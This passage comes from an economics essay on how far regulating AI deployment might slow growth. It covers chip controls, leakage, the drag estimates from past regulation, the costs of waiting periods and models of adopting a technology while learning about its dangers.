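Controls work better when they apply to something scarce and hard to hide. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips. A few companies design them, one Taiwanese company makes most of them, and the data centres that hold them need enormous amounts of power. India enforced its licences in a similar way, by rationing steel, cement and coal, because officials could count those more easily than they could inspect factories. People get around chip controls too. American prosecutors have brought several cases over the smuggling of restricted chips to China, and the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese developers despite American limits on chip sales. Chip controls are likely to work best at limiting the training of the largest models, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips.

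Large firms have more to lose than individuals from evading controls. A bank that builds its customer service around a model needs that model to stay lawful for years, and its auditors, regulators and shareholders would object to a secret workaround. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 when the government asked, although no law required it to. In Italy, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, many organisations prohibited the tools that people could have used to evade the ban, so people probably used them mainly on private devices.

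Leakage is therefore likely to be highest among individuals and lowest among large companies. Much of the economic benefit of AI depends on companies reorganising their work around it, which they cannot do in secret, while a person who wants to commit fraud needs only one account or one downloaded model. Leakage could remove much of a deployment control's protection against misuse while leaving most of its drag on growth. The trade-off is better for risks from large-scale use by companies, such as a faulty system that screens millions of job applicants, because the firms that cause the risk are the most likely to comply.

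A large market's rules can spread beyond its borders, because a company that sells everywhere often finds it cheaper to follow the strictest rule in all its products than to make separate versions. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which objects to this, reports that officials in New York, New Jersey and Maryland celebrated adopting California's standards. It adds that the Supreme Court has become reluctant to stop states from regulating beyond their borders. In 2023 the court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even if the pigs were raised in other states.

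Strict rules spread this way only if the market is valuable enough to justify complying and separate versions are expensive. A developer that can easily block one country's users will do that instead. When the developer cannot tell users apart, a control can affect more people than the government intended, as when the American order against foreign users of Fable and Mythos cut off Americans too.

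### Attempts at international agreement

Countries could reduce relocation by adopting the same limits, and several governments discussed this in 2026. In September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

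Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

None of these efforts has yet produced a limit on what companies may build or release, so they do not reduce leakage. Sharing information about incidents is easier to agree on because no country has to give up an advantage. A limit on releases would require each government to trust that the others were enforcing it, and with open-weight models, one country's refusal hurts all the others. Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how much China's participation would matter. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights and Amazon's Ergo became the best open model, open models' lag behind the closed frontier would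 grow from about three months to about six.

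## How large a brake the evidence implies for AI

The American estimate that regulation slows growth by 0.8 percentage points a year can imply that controls on AI would reduce output after ten years by anywhere from 1% to 19%, depending on how the estimate is applied. The range is wide because the estimate measures the effect of all federal rules on the whole economy, so it gives little guidance on how a control would affect one technology. A more useful estimate would depend on how much of AI's use a control covers, how far it slows that use, and how much use evades it. Under mid-range assumptions about these three factors, a control would remove about a sixth of AI's contribution to growth. That loss would be small if AI adds one percentage point to annual growth and very large if it adds ten.

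### How AI papers use the 0.8-point estimate

*AI Cap-and-Trade* offers no method for getting from the American estimate to the effect of one kind of control on one sector. It also cites McLaughlin and Wong's finding that 10% more state restrictions are associated with 0.37% less output, but applying that rate to AI gives absurd results. A law with 1,000 restrictive terms would raise the federal total by 0.09% and so lower output by about 0.003%. By the same method, a one-sentence ban on every new model would lower output by far less.

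Compliance costs are not a much better guide. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that a European company may spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the EU's AI Act. Even if a million companies spent that much, the total would be less than 0.2% of the EU's output. But compliance budgets leave out most of the loss from a strict control, which would come from AI that people could not use.

*Unsnarling the Red Tape* rounds the American estimate up to "nearly a full percentage point" in its abstract, but treats AI as a remedy for regulatory drag. Software could read regulations, find the rules that apply to a firm and automate some of the paperwork. If that works, slowing AI would also preserve some of the drag from other rules.

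Bornstein and Bedi's own proposal offers a better starting point than the figure they cite. They would use tradable permits to limit the electricity that companies use to run AI for customers. In their model, a firm chooses the amount of computation *x* that maximises −*x*^(−*k*) − *ax*, where *a* is the cost of each operation and *k* describes how quickly extra computation improves the results. Without permits, the firm chooses (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). If permits cost *b* per operation, *a* + *b* replaces *a*. When a permit costs as much as the computation itself, a firm with a *k* of 1 uses 29% less computation, and one with a *k* near zero uses almost 50% less. This predicts how a particular control affects a particular activity, though someone would still have to estimate how much useful work customers lose as a result.

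### Forecasts of AI's contribution to growth

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. Both are effects on spending, so a control that frightened investors could reverse them quickly. That would lower output by about 0.6% even if AI never made anyone more productive.

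Forecasts of AI's productivity gain differ greatly, even when economists use nearly the same formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares 2024 forecasts by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel with those in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Each forecast multiplies four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, the share of those tasks for which firms use it, the saving per use, and labour's share of income.

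| Forecast | Tasks affected | Share where firms use AI | Saving per use | Labour's share | Productivity gain, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 0.27 | 53.5% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 0.40 | 57% | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 2.10 |

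Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so a saving of 0.80 means costs fall by 55%. Acemoglu's inputs multiply to 0.66% over ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's multiply to 6.8%. The second result is about ten times larger because Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for every input.

The last column shows total factor productivity. Output grows more than productivity does, because higher productivity encourages firms to invest. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to output growth by 2030, while growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15% a year. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown 2026) gives their projections in dollars. The American economy would produce $33.6 trillion a year in January 2030 without AI, and $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion in the three scenarios. AI therefore adds 1.6%, 8% or 32% to output. Anthropic's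 research institute published this work, and Anthropic benefits if people expect AI to be important, though the modest scenario projects only a small effect.

Other forecasts fall between these extremes. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) predicts that language models will raise productivity by about 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year. It extrapolates from experiments in which each year of progress in the leading models cut the time people needed for a task by 8%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, half a point above the usual medium-term forecast. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) suggests 4–5% growth as a reasonable baseline for the next 10–15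 years.

Several people who work in AI expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, who said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote of 30% and beyond. Moll and Imas consider anything above 10% "extremely unlikely" in that period, although they think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun.

According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), forecasts differ so much largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, and most economists do not. The survey by Karger and colleagues instead found that most of the disagreement among experts came from their views on what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from their views on how capable it would become. Even when asked to assume a "rapid"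 scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists forecast growth of only 3.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. They answered before the advances of late 2026 and might now think it more likely, but that would not change the effects they expect it to have.

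Surveys like this are a poor baseline for measuring how much regulation slows growth, because the forecasts already allow for some regulation. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay the use of capable systems, and economists gave policy responses as one reason for expecting modest growth. Anyone who subtracts regulation's effect on growth from the 2.5% would count part of it twice. The right baseline is growth without the control in question, and nobody has surveyed experts about that.

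The calculations below therefore assume an economy that would grow 2% a year without AI. In the slow case, AI adds one percentage point, which lies between Aghion and Bunel's forecast and the one in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. In the fast case, it adds ten points, which puts growth at 12%, within Amodei's range. Starting from 100, output after ten years is 122 without AI, 134 in the slow case and 311 in the fast case.

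### Three readings of the American estimate

The table shows three ways of applying the American estimate to this economy. Each percentage is the output lost in the tenth year, compared with the same case without controls.

| Reading | Output, slow case | Loss | Output, fast case | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 134 | | 311 | |
| Growth falls by 0.8 points a year | 124 | 7.5% | 289 | 6.9% |
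| AI's contribution falls by 23% | 131 | 2.2% | 252 | 18.7% |
| AI's contribution starts one year late | 133 | 1.0% | 283 | 8.9% |

Subtracting 0.8 points from annual growth costs about the same share of output whether AI adds 1 point a year (the slow case) or 10 (the fast case). In the slow case it removes 80% of AI's contribution, which is close to a ban, and in the fast case it removes 8%. If Acemoglu is right that AI adds 0.07 points a year, the loss would be about eleven times AI's entire contribution. Subtraction makes sense only if controls on AI are part of a general build-up of rules that slows firms whether or not they use AI, and if that build-up is as large as all the federal rules the United States added between 1980 and 2012.

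Past regulatory drag can be treated as a proportional cut to growth. The American economy grew about 2.7% a year over that period and would have grown about 3.5% without the added rules, so the rules removed 23% of its growth. Applying the same share to AI's contribution gives a small loss in the slow case and a huge one in the fast case. A proportional cut fits a control that reduces the number of uses or the pace at which firms adopt them. In the formula the MIT Stone Center uses, the share of tasks on which firms use AI multiplies everything else, so halving it halves the gain. The 23% may not be right for AI, since it comes from all the rules together.

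A single one-year approval delay postpones AI's contribution to growth without reducing its yearly rate, so the economy permanently misses one year of extra growth. This assumes that adoption then follows the same path a year late, much as it seems to have done for mobile telephones in the United States. If buyers instead catch up as soon as the delay ends, the loss disappears.

The readings diverge because they differ on whether the loss grows with AI's contribution and whether it recurs every year. The effect of recurrence is clearer over a longer period. After twenty years in the fast case, the one-year delay still lowers output by 8.9%, while the 23% cut lowers it by 34%.

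The delay would reduce output more if growth were accelerating, because the economy would lose its final year of extra growth, which would be the fastest. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth in 2030 is 15%. If it would have been 2% without AI, reaching that point a year late would leave output about 11% lower.

All of this assumes that AI raises the growth rate for the whole ten years. If AI instead offers a limited gain that firms realize gradually, an economy that adopts AI more slowly eventually gets the same gain, and the loss fades. The forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel describe a limited gain, and the MIT Stone Center cautions that their yearly rates do not apply beyond the period they cover. Losses are therefore more likely to be temporary in the slow case than in the fast case, where AI both improves the technology and spreads it.

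### Building a brake from its parts

One can avoid the American figure altogether by asking what a particular control does. The share of AI's contribution that it removes is roughly

brake = coverage × slowdown × (1 − leakage)

Coverage is the share of AI's contribution that comes from uses the control applies to, and slowdown is how far the control cuts the pace of those uses. Suppose a control applies to uses that supply half of AI's contribution and halves their pace, and 30% of the covered use leaks. The brake is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 17.5%. In the slow case, AI's contribution to growth falls from 1 point to 0.825, and output after ten years is 1.7% lower. In the fast case, the contribution falls from 10 points to 8.25, and output is 14.6% lower. On Moll and Imas's baseline of about 4.5% growth, output would be about 4% lower.

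The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Brake | Loss, slow case | Loss, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 1.7% | 14.6% |
| Control covers 10% of uses | 3.5% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Control covers all uses | 35% | 3.3% | 27.2% |
| Pace falls by a quarter instead of half | 8.75% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| Covered uses stop completely | 35% | 3.3% | 27.2% |
| No leakage | 25% | 2.4% | 20.2% |
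| 80% leakage | 5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Coverage probably varies more from one control to another than any other factor. It depends on the value of the covered uses, which can be very different from their number. In India's delicensing, a gain of 22% in the freed industries came to only about half a percent of national output. The American review of 2026 applies to a few of the most advanced closed models. A firm that uses AI to answer routine emails can do so with last year's model, so the review covers only the extra value that customers get from the newest one. That extra value could be a small share of the total while most firms are still learning to use older models, and a much larger share if each generation makes new kinds of work possible. China's registration covers every public chatbot but exempts companies' internal systems, which would produce much of the growth in productivity.

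Halving the pace of AI deployment would roughly match what past rules did to the arrival of new products. Launches of phone apps fell by 47% around the time the EU's data-protection law took effect, and Peltzman found that the 1962 rules halved the number of new drugs. But counts of new products may exaggerate the effect on output. The same European law raised established firms' production costs by less than 1%. A control that mostly prevents launches by small developers might slow AI's contribution to output by much less than half, at least at first.

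Thirty percent leakage is close to the lowest survey estimate of the share of workers who use AI outside their employer's control. It may be too high for large companies and too low for individuals, and it would probably not stay constant for ten years. In 2023 Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of training a given model was falling by roughly 60% a year (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*). At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $10 million in five years, and many more organisations could build one unnoticed.

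The three parts also affect one another, because a control that covers more uses, or slows them more, gives people more reason to evade it. A complete ban on AI with 80% leakage gives a brake of 20%, hardly more than the moderate control in the first row. The two rows with 27.2% losses are therefore better read as upper limits than as predictions of what a very strict control would do.

### Waiting periods and model generations

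Whether a wait of 60 to 90 days is trivial next to ten years depends on what else has to stop while the developer waits.

Suppose the government reviews each new model for 90 days before release while the developer keeps working on the next one. Every model then reaches customers 90 days late, and the economy stays a quarter of a year behind no matter how many models go through the review.

Now suppose the developer must wait 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, as Amodei proposed in November for much more capable models. If a new generation would otherwise take 180 days and research stops during the wait, each generation takes 270 days. Progress slows to two thirds of its former pace, and after ten years the technology is more than three years behind where it would have been. If research continues at half speed during the wait, each generation takes 225 days and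 progress is 20% slower.

| Type of wait | 60 days, slow case | 60 days, fast case | 90 days, slow case | 90 days, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release is late, next model is not | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Every generation is late, research at half speed | 1.4% | 12.0% | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| Every generation is late, research stops | 2.4% | 20.2% | 3.2% | 26.1% |

The recurring losses are based on the assumption that AI's contribution to growth is proportional to the pace of research. That is too pessimistic for the slow case, in which firms would still have years of work absorbing existing models, but it could be about right for the fast case, because growth of 12% a year presumably depends on continual improvement. The loss also depends on how often the wait applies. If a model counted as "much more capable" after every 90 days of research, and research then stopped for 90 days,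 the pace would halve and the loss in the fast case would be 37%. If only one model in two years qualified, the effect would be slight.

If Ball is right that early sales pay for research, a release review would delay later models too. The first row of the table leaves this out, so its estimate is a minimum for developers who depend on current revenue.

The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* allow a rough check on the first row. If a year of progress cuts the time for a task by 8%, users who get each model 90 days late take about 2% longer. If the affected tasks made up a fifth of the economy, as Acemoglu assumes, output would be about 0.4% lower. That is in the same range as the slow case and well below the fast one.

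### When organisations already set the pace

The brake formula measures how much a control slows AI compared with the pace it would otherwise have had. If something else already limits that pace, the control may slow AI only slightly further.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than the speed of progress in capabilities does. Two of them made the historical case a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that use lags behind invention by decades in fields where safety is critical. They regard regulation as one of several bottlenecks, along with professional norms, inertia and political resistance.

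Recent evidence from companies fits this. Mollick (2026) reports in *The Organizational AI Gap* that in almost every company he hears about, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the company as a whole struggles to benefit. The small teams cause disputes about who does what, and nobody has worked out how to coordinate or train everyone else. Mollick is relaying conversations with executives at firms that adopted AI aggressively, so the multiples are impressions. But the pattern agrees with Carollo and colleagues' finding that most firms still make little use of AI.

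Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to reorganise its work around a new AI system, and approval of the system takes six. If the hospital can prepare while it waits, approval delays nothing. If it cannot start until it has the approved system, the process takes 30 months, which is 25% longer. The rule's effect depends on whether the two steps overlap, and past estimates of regulatory drag cannot show whether they will. Delays that come without warning are the least likely to overlap with other work. Anthropic carried out the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, and firms that had already reorganised around those models could not use the time to prepare.

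This argument implies a smaller slowdown. If organisations adopt AI more slowly than the control allows in 80% of the covered uses, the control makes no difference there. The brake then falls from 17.5% to 3.5%, and the loss in the slow case falls from 1.7% to 0.3%.

The same correction cannot apply in the fast case, because AI could not add ten percentage points a year to growth unless the economy had already overcome most of its organisational bottlenecks. New firms built around AI may have displaced the old ones, or AI systems may have learned to do the reorganising. If the hospital needed only three months to adapt, a six-month approval would become the main constraint whether or not the steps overlapped. So the same rule could reduce output by 0.3% in the slow case and 14.6% in the fast one, a wider gap than the difference in growth alone would produce.

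Existing rules can become a larger brake in the same way, even if no government adds a new one. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Suppose discovery takes two years and trials take eight. If AI cuts discovery to a few months, drugs arrive almost two years sooner, and nearly all of the remaining wait is for trials. Kapoor and colleagues think people too often end the discussion there, without asking whether testing could be faster, for instance by simulating some trials on computers. If so, reforming old rules could matter more for AI's contribution to medicine than anything governments do about the models themselves.

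### Whether rules bind harder when growth is fast

Multiplying coverage by slowdown assumes that AI's uses are independent, so that blocking a tenth of them reduces the gain by a tenth. This assumption fails when the uses depend on one another. For example, a factory that can design a product in an hour still has to wait if only a person may approve its safety.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models how the share of tasks left to people can limit output. Production requires many different tasks, and machines do most of them in almost unlimited quantity while people do the remaining share, *f*. Output then rises by a factor of *f*^((1−*ρ*)/*ρ*), where *ρ* is a negative number that describes how badly a shortage of one task holds up the rest. The paper cites estimates of *ρ* between about −1.2 and −0.14. If *ρ* is −1, the factor is 1/*f*², so output rises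 100-fold when people do a tenth of the tasks.

Now suppose a law requires people to do another tenth of the tasks. The factor drops from 100 to 25, and the economy loses 75% of its potential output. If people had still been doing half of the tasks, the factor would have dropped from 4 to about 2.8, a loss of 31%. The loss is larger in the more automated economy because the few human tasks limit total output. Output a hundred times larger is an upper limit, since the model lets machines supply unlimited work, and Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than their others. Even with less extreme numbers, though, rules that require human work in essential tasks cause larger losses as AI improves.

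Erdil and Besiroglu's review of the arguments about explosive growth, written for Epoch AI, made the best-known case that regulation would not stop AI from transforming the economy. They defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year worldwide and put the odds of it by 2100 at about even. Epoch AI's summary of the review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, listed regulation among the strongest counterarguments, along with slow automation and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from certain jobs, or use copyright law to withhold data. Erdil and Besiroglu judged it "unlikely" that such measures would block explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards would be so large and training would keep getting cheaper.

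They admitted that they had little history to support this, because few past technologies have multiplied output tenfold. Their main example is England, which banned the export of textile and other machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s, and Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s. England wanted to keep the machines from other countries and never tried to stop its own factories from using them, so the episode is good evidence about leakage across borders but weak evidence about how far a country can slow a technology at home. The export bans lasted about sixty years, long enough for a delay to matter a great deal even if it eventually failed.

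Besiroglu debated the question in 2023 with the economist Matt Clancy. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade. Assuming AI that could do nearly everything people do, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10–20%. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", including licences for medicine, law and plumbing, planning permission for buildings, and clinical trials for drugs. He thought that together they would prevent explosive growth, though no single one could. This resembles the argument that accumulated rules do harm that no single rule does, but Clancy's list also included scarce materials, the time crops take to grow, and people's preference for human performers. Besiroglu replied that enormous potential gains would give people powerful reasons to remove or bypass the obstacles.

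Erdil and Besiroglu revised their review in 2024 and kept both the even odds and the judgement on regulation. Current critics accept more of Erdil and Besiroglu's premises than Clancy did. Moll and Imas agree that AI's abilities are exploding but still expect growth of only 4–5%, because they think those abilities will raise output only after long and variable lags. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their forecast for the next 15 years and Erdil and Besiroglu's for the century could both be right. For a control lasting a decade, the nearer forecast matters more, and it implies a brake closer to the slow case than to the fast one.

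If growth is fast, a costly control may not last ten years. Voters and companies would press a government hard to repeal rules that were holding back 15% of output. With fast growth, the 17.5% brake would cost 4.6% of output if it lasted three years instead of ten. Besiroglu's argument about incentives is more convincing as a prediction of how long controls would last than as a reason to think they would have no effect while in force. India kept its licences for decades after its own committees found that they were failing, but the cost was much harder to see than a 15% gap in output would be.

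## What slowing AI deployment would cost and what it could buy

Slowing AI would cost some people far more than others, but it could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough harm. A one-year delay that costs 1% of a year's output breaks even if it reduces the chance of losing a whole year's output by one percentage point. If AI would have added ten percentage points to annual growth, the delay would have to reduce that chance by nearly nine points to break even. Economists disagree about how much waiting reduces the risk. Some assume that people discover harms as time passes, and others that people discover them only by using the technology.

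### Who pays and who gains

A delay does the most harm to people who would have used AI heavily and have no good substitute. A firm that can do the same work with last year's model loses little, but a patient with an untreatable disease could lose years of life if the delay holds back a cure.

Small firms pay more relative to their size. The upper estimate for complying with the EU's AI Act is $35,000 a year, which is 7% of revenue for a firm with sales of $500,000 and 0.007% for one with sales of $500 million.

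People in poorer countries can lose from decisions they had no part in, as foreign users did when the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A 1% loss of income also does more harm to a family that spends most of its money on food than to a rich one.

Established firms can gain from a control that keeps rivals out. Suppose it lets the only approved seller charge a million customers $12 a month instead of $10, and none of them cancels. The seller gains $24 million a year from its customers. Output doesn't change, so an estimate of lost output would not include this transfer.

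Slower deployment gives workers whose jobs AI would replace more time to adjust. Suppose an occupation is going to shrink by 30%, 4% of the people in it retire or change careers each year, and employers don't replace them. If the change takes five years, these departures reduce the workforce by about 18%, and employers have to make the rest of the cut through layoffs. If it takes ten years, departures account for the full 30%. Customers pay for the extra time through higher prices, and people who would have taken new AI-related jobs have to wait for them.

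### Converting lost growth into lives

In *Socialism Kills*, a 2009 Cato Institute paper on the harm done by India's slow growth, the economic journalist Swaminathan Aiyar estimates that if India had begun its economic reforms a decade earlier, 14.5 million more children would have survived, 261 million more people would have become literate and 109 million more would have escaped poverty.

India's income per head grew 2.89% a year in the 1980s, 4.19% in the 1990s and 6.78% in the early 2000s, according to a passage of Aiyar's paper quoted by Econlib (2009), an economics blog. In his alternative history, India reached each of these rates a decade sooner and then stayed at 6.78%. He estimated infant mortality at these higher incomes from how it had changed with income since 1971. He reports in his column *Delayed economic reform killed 14.5 million children*, on his website Swaminomics, that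 in 2008, 27 of every 1,000 babies would have died before their first birthday instead of 54.

His scenario amounts to ten years of income per head growing 6.78% a year instead of 1.49%, the rate in the three decades after independence. That would have made Indians about 66% richer by 2008. For this increase to halve infant mortality, each 1% of extra income has to reduce it by about 1.4%.

Other estimates of this link are much smaller. In *Childhood Mortality and Economic Growth*, Bhalotra (2006) used mothers' reports on about 164,000 children in 15 Indian states. After removing fixed differences between states and changes that affected all of them, such as better medicine, she found that deaths before age five fell 0.59% for each 1% of extra income. A later study by Bhalotra compared children of the same mother and found that infant deaths in rural areas fell 0.33% for the same rise in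 income. In *Wealthier is Healthier*, Pritchett and Summers used data for 58 developing countries to try to isolate the effect of income itself. Bhalotra cites estimates of theirs from 0.12% to 0.31%.

The table applies these links to Aiyar's 66%.

| Fall in child deaths for each 1% of extra income | Infant deaths per 1,000 births in 2008 | Deaths avoided per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4%, implied by Aiyar's figures | 27 | 27 |
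| 0.59%, Bhalotra, all years | 40 | 14 |
| 0.44%, Bhalotra, after 1981 | 43 | 11 |
| 0.33%, Bhalotra, rural infants | 46 | 8 |
| 0.12%, lowest from Pritchett and Summers | 51 | 3 |

Bhalotra did find a link as strong as Aiyar's, 1.37%, but only for births between 1970 and 1977. It weakened as growth sped up, perhaps because more of the remaining deaths were of newborns, whose survival depends less on income. Farm growth saved more children than other growth, whereas licensing mainly held back industry. Income isn't enough by itself, since infant mortality in India is higher than its income would predict (Dimble and Menon, 2017), and Bhalotra notes that Bangladesh reduced child deaths faster than India despite slower growth.

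Aiyar also assumes that earlier reform would have brought forward all of India's later growth. But growth had begun to speed up around 1980, before most of the reforms. In a 2016 essay for the Cato Institute, Aiyar attributed the faster growth of the 1980s to modest liberalisation and a government spending spree that "was unsustainable". The share of Indians of working age was also rising, which reform could not have sped up, and readers of the Econlib post pointed to changes in oil prices and political stability.

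Aiyar defended his method by comparing it with the economist Amartya Sen's estimate that discrimination had left 100 million women "missing". A demographer later reduced Sen's figure to 60 million, and people were no less horrified. Aiyar wrote that he would shrug if a better model put his own figure at 10 million. That is reasonable for judging whether slow growth was a tragedy, but anyone weighing lost growth against a risk needs to know whether the toll is 14 million or 2 million.

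The License Raj also can't account for all of the 14.5 million deaths, since Aiyar's reforms include trade, taxes and much else. Delicensing in 1985 directly raised output by about half a percent. Using Bhalotra's 0.59%, about 25 million births a year and the 2008 mortality rate, that gain would have saved roughly 4,000 infants a year. Even a small drag on output can therefore cause thousands of infant deaths a year in a large, poor country.

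### Waiting to learn whether a technology is safe

Some slowness may be worthwhile if waiting can prevent harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. The estimated chance of disaster falls with each year that passes without one. With their numbers, it starts at 20% and drops to about 8% after 20 such years.

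In the model, an industry should switch when

gain from switching now > chance of disaster now × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

The loss includes both the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. Industries where the new technology could do little damage should therefore adopt it early, and those where it could do the most damage should wait longest. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

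Acemoglu and Lensman found that society should often adopt a technology more slowly if it is improving faster. This is partly because they assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-improving technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Delaying it also sacrifices a smaller share of its value. If people discount the future by 4% a year and the technology's output grows 2.6% a year, each year's delay reduces the present value of that output by about 1.4%. If output grows 3.8% a year, the reduction is only 0.2%.

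The table shows when industries would switch under their rule. It uses their example, in which damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output and half of the industries that have switched could not switch back after a disaster.

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First industry switches | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
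| All have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Adoption of the faster-improving technology starts sooner because it soon becomes much better than the old one, but finishes 16 years later because the most dangerous industries wait for more reassurance.

These dates are not a timetable for AI, which more than a billion people already use. The result also depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it faster. The model doesn't cover the fast case, in which AI raises growth to 12% a year, because it requires growth to stay below the discount rate. It also assumes that the technology keeps improving even if nobody uses it. If sales pay for research, as Dean Ball argues, waiting would also slow that improvement, a loss the model leaves out.

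Acemoglu and Lensman also found that companies left to themselves adopt the technology too fast, because they don't bear all of the harm. A social media platform, for example, may profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. A single tax on using the technology slows adoption in every industry, but it can't make the most harmful industries adopt last if they are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting low-risk industries choose freely and barring the riskiest ones until the technology has a good record. The EU's AI Act is roughly similar in that it sets stricter requirements for high-risk uses.

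### When people learn only by using it

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the danger becomes clearer with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where people discover the harm only by using the technology, so regulators learn nothing by keeping it off the market.

His model has two periods. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, the technology would be worth using only if the chance of harm was below 25%. The table shows how learning from use changes this.

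| Situation | Use it fully | Use it partly | Don't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Below 25% | | Above 25% |
| Learning from use, and people can stop | Below 39% | | Above 39% |
| Learning from use, but people cannot stop | Below 15% | 15–29% | Above 29% |

These limits come from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft. Two of the draft's formulas don't match its payoffs, and using one of them would change the 39% limit to 61%.

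If people can stop using a technology, it makes sense to try it even when it is expected to cause a small loss at first, because they can end the trial if it goes badly and may gain more later if it goes well. If they cannot stop, an optimistic regulator should be more cautious than if there were nothing to learn from a trial, and a somewhat pessimistic one should still allow a limited trial.

How well this fits AI depends on the harm. Before a model is sold, testers can measure whether it finds software vulnerabilities, but they cannot measure in a laboratory how chatbots will change the way students learn, because that depends on how millions of people respond. Gans gives education as an example of an effect that early tests might get wrong.

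The case for waiting is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones. Deploying a closed model is nearly reversible because its developer can switch it off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The American framework nevertheless leaves open-weight models out.

### Speed limits

In practice, regulators learn about a technology's dangers both as it is scaled up and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns in both ways and decides each period how far to scale up a technology, which it cannot then scale back. The company may know more about the dangers than the regulator. It may also care less about harm to others, or stand to gain more than society does if the technology succeeds.

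They found that the best rule is a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A regulator might let a company offer a model to 100,000 people in the first month and a million in the second, then tighten or loosen the next cap depending on what went wrong.

The cap guarantees society the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however it learns. A company that stops short of the cap probably expects bad news, and one more willing than society to take risks will hold back only when society would also want it to. If the company wants to go faster than the cap allows, the regulator cannot tell whether it has good news or is ignoring the harm to others, so the regulator keeps the cap in place. Koh and Sanguanmoo also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee removes the regulator's temptation to change the rule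 partway through.

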